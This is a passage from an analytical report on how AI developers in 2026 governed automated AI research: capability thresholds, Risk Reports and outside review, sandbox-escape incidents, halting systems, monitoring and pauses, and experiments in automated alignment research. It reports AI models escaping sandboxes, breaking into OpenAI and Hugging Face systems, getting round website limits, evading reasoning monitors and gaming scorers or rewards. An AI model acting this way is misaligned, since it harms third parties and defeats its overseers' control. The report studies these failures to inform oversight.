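The same revision excludes a case that the earlier wording had left open, in which ideas get harder to find as quickly as AI adds research labour. Progress then stays at its old pace, though it would be far slower without AI. Anthropic does not count this as crossing the threshold, because it wants the threshold to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and here the two effects might continue to cancel out. The exclusion makes sense for predicting explosive progress, but it is less reassuring about control. People could also lose track of heavily automated research that moves at the old pace, and this would not cross the policy's threshold until AI could replace the entire research staff.

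### What the Risk Reports claimed

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models every three to six months. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field.

METR reviewed that argument in May and did not think it adequately supported the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it, which is roughly what METR found at the company that autumn. METR did accept that the risk was very low, but because it had by then tested the model itself and no one had publicly reported the model automating any key field. METR also updated its *Review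 of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to allow for changes Anthropic was expected to make, and reached the same verdict.

Anthropic's conclusion was therefore correct, but its argument had not established it. This did little harm with Opus 4.6, which was far enough from full automation that Anthropic could reach the right answer with a poor argument. Stronger models left less margin for error. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

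Anthropic published its second report on 14 August. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because the models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests. (The article describes this rating as unchanged, although METR described the February conclusion as "very low".) Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased system, "Model 2", that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release it but was not broadly slowing development. A model withheld from customers can still speed up research inside the company.

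The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August stated that AI was not yet speeding up research by a factor of two. The private version was much less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The threshold is a doubling, so readers of the public version would conclude that Anthropic had not reached it, although the private version left that uncertain.

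### Had Anthropic crossed the line?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November, alongside its larger assessment of Anthropic's acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, the last date the report covered, posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. These judgments are compatible because the threshold measures the pace of progress, which can increase well before a company's models are able to cause a catastrophe.

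Cotra went further the next day and wrote that, on METR's findings, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already.

Anthropic compares the current rate both with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much and with the rate it would expect without that contribution. METR's central estimate meets the first comparison, but the second comes to only about 1.7, since AI probably did not cause all of the gain. Anthropic was therefore still slightly short in early November if its policy requires a doubling on the second comparison too. The policy probably doesn't require this, because Anthropic also considers whether automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, which would be redundant if AI already had to account for all of it. The uncertainty of METR's estimate is a bigger weakness in Cotra's case.

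Anthropic's position changed within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in an amended prospectus of 2 November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, the system card for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had determined that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

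Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements are compatible, because the system card assessed only Mythos 5.2, while the amendment also took account of the progress Anthropic expected to make. The policy does allow Anthropic to cross the threshold based on what it expects. The remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about the date of the crossing, which METR's review suggests may have been as early as July. A July date would mean a difference of about four months, during which Anthropic could have prepared for the next stage and the public could have known about it.

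### What crossing obliges Anthropic to do

The policy does not require Anthropic to stop when it reaches the threshold. Its most demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither its own employees, including the chief executive, nor even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, while allowing for the possibility that AI has tampered with the evidence.

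The company expects to carry out some plans regardless of what its competitors do. It will fund unconventional "moonshot" research on security, keep comprehensive logs of critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for signs of trouble. It also plans systematic alignment tests, and wants its own staff to become better at breaking its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try. An outside expert is to review its reports on these measures.

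Some of the work was under way long before November. Anthropic had launched the moonshot projects by April, and METR had already reviewed the sections on automated research in both Risk Reports. By early July, however, Anthropic doubted that one idea, isolated computer networks, was feasible within the next one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

The firmest new requirement is for outside review. If a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a reviewer would need, outside reviewers must examine the whole report, with almost nothing redacted, and comment publicly. A highly capable model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has announced that the company has crossed it, but says that its newest released model has not. Read literally, the policy would therefore let Anthropic publish another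 heavily redacted report without the compulsory review, provided it had not concluded that any model in the report had crossed. That would be a poor way to treat an early warning. The next report, due by mid-February 2027, will show whether Anthropic uses this gap.

Anthropic also promises to delay development in two situations, but neither seems likely to apply. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Such evidence would be hard to find, since OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, in which case it must delay until its own precautions match theirs. It could hardly have that evidence about companies that have not published a threshold. In other situations, Anthropic says it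 would "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the decision to Anthropic.

Anthropic may adopt a stricter rule. According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the first amended prospectus, Anthropic told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering changing its policy to preserve human control. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as the newest.

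### Do thresholds move when models approach them?

Between October 2024 and July 2026 Anthropic revised its research threshold four times. The last revision came five weeks before a report in which Anthropic's central estimate was just short of the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to modify thresholds that their models have technically crossed, and argues that they should honour them anyway. Anthropic's policy makes such changes fairly easy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of implementing the policy, make the final judgement on each Risk Report and also propose changes to the policy, although the board has to approve them.

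In its defence, Anthropic argues that the early definitions measured risk badly, and good evidence supports this. In late 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That is well within the two-to-eight-hour range of Anthropic's original benchmark, and no dramatic danger followed. A developer that had halted because of that benchmark would have done so for little benefit, and might have made the next warning less credible. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and refusing to correct a bad measure would not make a company safer.

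The November announcement is also evidence against the most cynical view, because Anthropic declared the threshold met based on what it expected, without waiting for a released model to cross it. It could have rewritten the definition a fifth time, or used METR's wide range of estimates to insist that nothing was certain.

But poor measurement cannot explain why Anthropic stopped promising to withhold models until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave competition as the reason, and competition affects how much a precaution hurts a company's business, not how dangerous the model is. Poor measurement also doesn't fully explain why the lower threshold disappeared, since its replacement is hard to measure too, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that earlier thresholds with less demanding responses might be sensible. A developer could answer most of the suspicion by applying each new definition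 only to models it had not yet begun to train.

### Applying the four tests

All three companies wrote down their thresholds before announcing that they had reached one. Anthropic's current definition was four months old when the company made its announcement. OpenAI has done less well at specifying its response, since nobody outside the company can tell which safeguards would end a halt at the Critical threshold.

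The second test is whether the measure binds, and here a severe response has a drawback, since it discourages a company from declaring that a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI has promised the most severe response, so it has the strongest reason to avoid concluding that a model is Critical. Anthropic's response is now mild enough that it could announce a crossing in a share prospectus with little disruption to its plans. An honest announcement is valuable, but a strict measure has to constrain the company that makes it, and Anthropic's 2025 policy came closer to this than its current one. Google DeepMind's security levels are recommendations, so they also bind less than OpenAI's promise.

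Of the three companies, Anthropic easily does best on outside checks. METR criticized its February report and publicly disagreed with it about whether it had crossed the threshold in July, while there is no comparable public dispute over self-improvement at the other two. But Anthropic heavily redacted METR's acceleration assessment, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate worry when the subject is how to speed up AI research, but it leaves the public having to trust METR on much of the case.

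OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a second threshold for automated research with a stronger response, so their precautions should grow as automation does. Anthropic now has only one threshold, which it has already reached. If Anthropic's progress went from twice the old pace to five times, which is OpenAI's figure for its Critical level, Anthropic would not cross another threshold for automated research.

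## Restrictions and pauses placed on research systems

Companies use capability thresholds to decide when to act. Other measures apply while AI agents are working, and determine which networks the agents can reach, what monitors them and how quickly someone can stop them. Developers had some of these measures before the summer of 2026, but introduced most of the strictest ones after their own models had broken into other people's computers.

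### The incidents of July 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, briefly describes the main incident. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show the full risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Outside investigations and a lawsuit by California followed.

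The Stack cites a Financial Times report that earlier tests had shown models could escape their environments and attempt real damage, and that OpenAI had been told its training approach could lead to a hacking incident. According to Enterprise DNA, OpenAI also disclosed on 20 July that an unreleased model built to work alone for long periods had repeatedly left its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it. The same model had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős in May. OpenAI suspended its staff's access to the model and later restored some access under tighter controls.

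Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers four similar incidents. In three, disclosed on 30 July, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. AISI reported the fourth on 4 August. In a later assessment, Anthropic stressed that the models had pursued nothing beyond their assigned exercises and had sometimes tried to stop. They did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done. But when the company edited the record of one test to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that its surroundings were real, the model still attacked. Developers therefore can't count on a model to hold back when it has good evidence that its target is real.

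The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's four incidents happened during hacking tests, not AI research. They matter for automated research because companies use the same models for that work, and an agent inside a laboratory starts much closer to the training systems than an outside hacker does.

### Working without the internet

The simplest restriction is to disconnect the agent from the internet. By the autumn, OpenAI had moved its most advanced training offline. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for training and evaluation, surrounded by several layers of isolation. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presents this as the normal arrangement for frontier training. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the job stops automatically if monitoring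 detects that a model has reached the internet.

Anthropic took a similar step on 9 October, when it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, and that Anthropic had cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company also planned better monitoring and more frequent public reports on its models' behaviour, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

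A stored copy of the web goes out of date, so an agent working offline can't look up last week's paper or download a new version of a program. Some tests also need a live internet connection to be realistic. Anthropic allows outside evaluators to request one for its unreleased models, but first wants to know whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that strays outside its task.

Isolation also fails when it is set up wrongly. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that configuration was wrong in the July incidents. It now asks its testing partners to check the environment before every evaluation and to let the model try to get out under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved, since agents facing an impossible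 task often look for other ways to complete it, and to phrase limits as instructions. The July prompts had falsely stated that Claude had no internet access, which Anthropic thinks may have led the models to doubt that the systems they found were real.

OpenAI uses its strongest models to red-team its containment, which means attacking it on the company's behalf to find weaknesses. The models found several. Unlike a fixed checklist, these tests get harder as the models get more capable. However, the method depends on the models reporting everything they find, so it works best if they are already fairly trustworthy.

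Offline training covers only part of automated research. The agents that OpenAI's researchers run all day need access to the company's code, data and computing clusters to fix broken experiments. In OpenAI's November paper, the safeguards are sandboxes while a model is in research, and alignment tests and close monitoring once staff are using it. As agents take over more of the research, the company's safety therefore depends more on monitoring them and being able to stop them.

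### Halting a job

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the system, AI monitors read a model's reasoning and actions and, depending on how serious a problem looks, either alert somebody or order a stop. A stop order goes to Control Room with the job's identification number, and the system refuses the job's next request for model output because the job no longer has permission. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay of up to 35 seconds, which occurs because permissions are stored briefly between checks.

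If Control Room breaks down, or if anyone switches it off or tampers with it, it refuses all requests by default. This default is right for a system that might have to stop an agent capable of attacking it, because an agent that disabled Control Room would also cut off its own access to the model. By 10 November the system covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company was extending it to other research.

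The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* covers the monitoring that OpenAI announced in August. If an alert took the 30 minutes in that title, the halt would account for only about 2% of the total delay. A halt also does not undo what the agent has already done. A faster switch is worthwhile, but OpenAI would probably gain more from faster detection.

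Detection can take far longer than half an hour. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, tended to cheat on its tasks to earn rewards, and Anthropic did not discover this until late in training.

### Monitoring and its limits

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Researchers compete for computing power more than for any other resource, so this is a substantial sacrifice and good evidence that OpenAI takes the problem seriously.

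Anthropic's new monitor for hacking tests looks for attempts to probe or escape the environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The company also built a version for reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. That version needed a different design because a model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor instead of stopping the behaviour.

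Written reasoning has the same problem. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model may stop mentioning shortcuts but keep taking them. Anyone who judged it only by its reasoning would then think it had improved.

Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise written reasoning during training, because it worries that models would learn to hide their actual reasoning. It still found that several software errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise that reasoning. It has since added technical safeguards against such errors.

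Models may also evade such monitors without faulty training. In a system card, OpenAI reports that its Astra-class models, then its most capable, could evade monitors that read their reasoning. These results came largely from tests in which the company told the models to evade monitoring. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI still took the trend seriously and concluded that developers need ways to check a model's alignment without relying on its reasoning.

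Written reasoning is still useful because many models describe what they are about to do, and a monitor that also checks commands and network traffic can catch some of what the reasoning omits. But a developer can't treat reasoning that looks harmless as proof of good behaviour, particularly if recent training might have affected what the model writes.

### Safety cases and reviews between stages

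Restrictions like these are easier to assess if a company writes down the assumptions it is relying on. OpenAI had done this for a training run whose safety case, according to a company statement quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), assumed that the model had no route to the live internet and that monitors would notice if it found one. The first assumption proved wrong on 20 September 2026, when an agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot service.

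This failure was embarrassing, but the safety case was still useful. Once OpenAI knew which assumption had failed, it knew that other runs relying on the same network restrictions might also be unsafe, which gave it a reason to stop them. Without a written argument, the company could more easily have fixed the one gap and continued.

Eight days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case like those in other safety-critical industries, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that the arguments can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of AI capability can bring unpredicted behaviour. Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices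 and incident investigation.

By November OpenAI also required a review before a model moved from research to use by its own staff, and another before public release. The first review matters more for automated research, because a company that examines a model only before releasing it may already have used it for months to build the next one. But the reviewers work for OpenAI, which wants its researchers to have its best model as soon as possible and makes the final decision.

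### The pauses

Developers have also stopped some work altogether, usually for days or weeks and never across the whole company. The table lists the main cases in 2026.

| When | Who stopped what | Reason | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic discarded three days of RL training on Mythos Preview | The model was earning rewards without doing the tasks properly | Changes to the training tasks |
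| April, for about a month | Anthropic froze changes to the environments it uses for RL | It was producing them faster than it could check them | Renewed certification of every repaired environment |
| From 20 July | OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments | Agents had compromised its research infrastructure | Significant additional restrictions |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | OpenAI paused RL on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident | Stronger environments, red-teaming and wider monitoring |
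| Summer, for several weeks | Anthropic paused higher-risk RL on unreleased models | Its own July incidents | A new monitor, and manual review for some environments |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet | Proof that the gap was closed, and more red-teaming |

OpenAI has not given exact dates for the two-week pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates it to July, so much of it was probably over when the public heard about it. Some research continued during the pause under stronger controls. In late August, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026) reported that the company had resumed some smaller training runs but was still holding back its largest planned RL run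 while it gathered evidence from the smaller ones. Delaying the largest run may have been a bigger concession than the two-week pause, because it was the run most likely to produce a much more capable model.

The September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and any use of the most capable models with tools, which includes most of what a research agent does. OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September, but the company at first stopped only the affected run and decided on the wider halt later. Condon reported that this decision came within hours of another disclosure on Friday 25 September, about OpenAI agents that had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. If the wider halt began that day, it lasted about six days instead of eleven.

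OpenAI told Condon that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to have to pause again. Its more detailed condition, closing a known gap and completing another round of red-teaming, was better because somebody could check it. But OpenAI did not say how much red-teaming would be enough, and it decided for itself that it had done enough.

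### What happened to the computing power

OpenAI has published figures on how one of its restrictions affected its research. On 7 August 2026 it found preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of models at that level, so the company restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

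These three numbers are enough to calculate how much of the computing power Astra had been using. Let s be its share of the total before the restriction. The fall was 0.592 × s and the rise was 0.172 × (1 − s). Since the rise was 85% of the fall,

0.172 × (1 − s) = 0.85 × 0.592 × s

which gives s ≈ 0.255. The next table sets the total before the restriction at 100.

| RL work that OpenAI analysed | Before | Week after | Change |
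|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −59.2% |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +17.2% |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3% |

Astra had therefore been using about a quarter of the computing power, and the total fell by only about 2%. Even if OpenAI had stopped all work on Astra, the total would have fallen by less than 4% at the same rate of substitution. If the 20% monitoring overhead applied to all the same work, it would take far more computing power away from research than this restriction did.

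As a safety measure, the restriction worked roughly as intended. OpenAI was worried about what Astra might do in a poorly secured environment, and afterwards Astra did much less work and did it in more secure environments. Sending chips to other models did not make Astra more dangerous that week.

The restriction probably did very little to slow AI research. Researchers can test many ideas on a less capable model and later apply the successful ones to the best model. OpenAI itself concludes that computing power "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls arrive, and that debates about the pace of AI should consider where that computing power goes. Anyone who wants a slowdown would have to limit total computing power or the kind of research it supports, because a limit on one model leaves the rest of the laboratory free to continue.

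The figures cover a single week and only some RL work, and they measure chip use rather than discoveries. Other models might have received some of the extra computing power anyway, although researchers at OpenAI reported finding other uses for chips they could no longer use on Astra. Astra's allocation had also fallen before 7 August because of the July restrictions, so its usual share may have been higher than a quarter. Shifting chips to other models would be harder if one model used most of the computing power, since researchers would have to find enough useful work for the others.

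The July shutdown, by contrast, closed a service that training in general depended on, and OpenAI reports a sharp decline in the computing power used for RL while teams adapted to the new environment. Restricting shared infrastructure leaves researchers fewer alternatives. The September pause fell between the two. It stopped more kinds of work than the Astra restriction but applied only to the most capable models, so the chips it freed could still have gone to other models.

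### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down. Condon noted that the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI had now done so. On 31 August, Anthropic had distinguished two kinds of pacing: a company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, or the whole field can agree on rules that stop competition from weakening precautions. Anthropic wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the second kind as soon as possible. The word "lawful" probably refers to competition law, which limits what rival companies can agree to.

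Anthropic had done a fair amount of the first kind, much of it before the summer's incidents. In the spring it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training to work on safeguards, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it returned to its earlier work. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in over 10% of the RL environments it was using and stopped using those environments until their owners repaired them.

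An experiment suggests that this was worth the delay. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. Anthropic's released models did not behave nearly as badly in the hacking simulations. But the company admits that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of its automated warnings, and it thinks the remaining flaws may have contributed to the July incidents.

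Anthropic did not announce a general pause after Amodei's call. METR estimated that in October Anthropic's models were still improving about twice as fast as in the earlier period. In November, Anthropic released a new model and announced that it had reached its own threshold for accelerated research. It might have progressed even faster without its precautions. The evidence suggests that it slowed certain kinds of work while its overall progress remained very fast.

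Amodei can reasonably reply that he asked the industry to slow down and never promised that Anthropic would do so alone. OpenAI makes a similar argument about competition. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal in which the company said that pausing its most capable models had hurt it competitively, and called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not yet specified the limit or how a developer would pass the check.

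Governments could make such an agreement easier to enforce, but the US president does not want a slowdown. Condon reported that Trump had agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about the dangers of AI, and had then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Until that changes, the companies would have to rely on each other. OpenAI's September pause shows that one leading developer can stop its most important training for several days without waiting for its rivals, but it is much weaker evidence that a company could stop for a year.

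### How the measures do on the four tests

Only some of these measures existed before they were needed. Before July, Anthropic had already rolled back training, frozen its environments and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. OpenAI restricted Astra under an existing written rule, and it acted on preliminary evidence instead of waiting for proof. These are the best examples of precautions set in advance. The real-time monitor for Anthropic's hacking tests, OpenAI's offline training and OpenAI's wider pauses came after an incident. They are now in place for future incidents, but they were designed around failures that had already happened, and the September incident followed two months of improvements at OpenAI.

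Control Room prevents an agent from continuing without permission, but it does not oblige OpenAI's managers to stop anything. OpenAI did pause twice, and both pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage. However, no published rule specified in advance how serious an incident had to be to require a pause, and the company decided when to restart.

Outsiders had little part in those decisions. Anthropic planned to have METR review its July incidents, which could expose a bad explanation after the fact, but neither company says an outsider must check a repaired system before training resumes.

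The measures have become stronger as models have become more capable, and OpenAI's use of its best models to attack its own containment should help this continue. But the usual triggers for stronger measures have been hacking ability and incidents. None of the rules described here becomes stricter when agents take over a larger share of research, even though more agents with access to the company's code and clusters would give the monitors more to watch and leave people less time to respond to each alert.

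## Safety plans, staff and computing power

Restrictions on research agents apply to existing systems. Under Principle 20, people should also plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". A developer could run a very secure laboratory and still not know how to control the systems it hopes to build in two years. In 2023 OpenAI specified the resources it would devote to that problem, but by most accounts it did not deliver them.

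### The Superalignment programme

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. TweakTown's *OpenAI disbands team dedicated to mitigating existential risk of AI* quotes the team's launch announcement: "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it at very large scale so that AI would do most of the remaining work. OpenAI gave the project four years and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023.

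OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, even though its total computing budget never came close to the promised 20%. Leike wrote on resigning that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, according to Lawfare. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its other research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024).

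The pledge was also badly specified. Quartz reported a source's complaint that OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. Also, 20% of the computing power secured by mid-2023 is a fixed amount, while the total keeps growing. If OpenAI's computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year, like the world's stock of AI chips, that amount would have been about 6% of the total by mid-2024 and 0.6% by mid-2026. So even if OpenAI had provided the full amount every year, it could have used very little of its computing power for alignment.

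Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, reported that OpenAI had since broken up another team, formed in September 2024, and given its members other roles. But many people at OpenAI still work on alignment. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the company listed several safety research teams, including one called Automating Alignment.

OpenAI has raised the central idea of Superalignment to its first company-wide priority, which is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. The 2023 plan was for an alignment researcher with its own budget, while the current plan is for a general AI researcher that can also do alignment. OpenAI has not announced a share of the researcher's time for alignment.

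Some of the people continued to work on the idea elsewhere. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune (2024) listed among the safety researchers leaving OpenAI that year, co-wrote a paper with Leike on one of Anthropic's recent experiments in automated alignment research.

### Can AI do the safety work?

The argument for this approach is that if AI speeds up research, it can speed up safety research too, so that safety keeps pace. Anthropic gives this reason for its own experiments. The argument holds only if AI can take over safety research about as early as capability research (the work of making models more able), people can check the results, and companies direct enough of the new labour to safety.

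*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) describes how such a programme would run. It starts with agents that can do experimental safety work and that people have confirmed are not scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. These agents help people assess whether the next model is safe. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys that model, which then helps to assess its own successor. People hand over more of the research each time. The hope is that each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, so that the older model can still handle the problem of aligning it.

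Every assessment in a chain like this has to be right. If each one had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations would be about 40%.

Safety research will probably be automated later than capability research. Someone trying to improve a model's coding can train it, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely give a very powerful model the chance to cause a disaster to see whether it would. They therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and have to judge what the results imply about the real system. Pachocki makes the related point that current training algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify.

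The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that "we have a real shot" at doing so. Yet in the discussion below the piece, he accepts that capability research may well be inherently easier to automate, and says that restraint on capabilities is extremely important even if automated alignment succeeds. Even one of the plan's more careful defenders, then, does not think it justifies going ahead at full speed.

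Checking the results is harder still. Bowkis and colleagues worry about unnoticed errors, even when no agent is attempting sabotage. Developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones people are worst at spotting. Agents also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

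Correct results can still add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose three tests would each miss a scheming model one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But suppose half of each test's misses have the same cause, which is that the model recognises it is being tested. All three then miss it about 5% of the time, fifty times as often. Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to have more of these shared failures than human research because the agents share weights and training data.

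Carlsmith would start by doing an enormous amount of work that experiments or formal proofs can check, then use the results to improve methods for judging the rest, such as techniques for detecting scheming. This order seems right. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that experiments that look clear-cut involve many small judgement calls, and that nobody has a good method for combining correlated evidence. Later work usually exposes early mistakes in capability research, but in alignment research the company may already have deployed the model by the time a mistake is found.

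Finally, somebody has to assign the agents to safety work. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that if computing power remains scarce, bureaucracy and office politics will still determine how it is divided between research directions. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost that kind of contest, and its leader resigned and told the public why. Automation could make such losses harder to see, because a manager could move thousands of agents from alignment to coding in an afternoon without any agent resigning.

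### Two experiments at Anthropic

The evidence so far is more encouraging than those objections might suggest, at least for problems with a clear score. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that Superalignment had worked on. A small, weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, standing in for people who will have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. The measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

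PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the weak teacher scored 60% and the strong model would score 80% when trained on correct answers, a student that reached 70% would have a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They did much better when each started from a different research direction, because otherwise they converged on the same few ideas.

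They also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. The agents had unlimited access to a service that scored their answers. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were correct. On a coding task, they simply ran the programs they were supposed to judge. When the researchers fixed one loophole, the agents found others.

The agents' best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, but another of their leading ideas produced no significant gain when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not found the right way to draw out what the model knew. Even so, the lack of improvement is a reason not to take the 0.97 result as a sign that the problem is nearly solved.

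In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training on one chip per attempt. A separate program scored the results, and a hidden benchmark tested whether the improvement carried over to new cases. The improvement carried over for all ten failures and also held on larger models.

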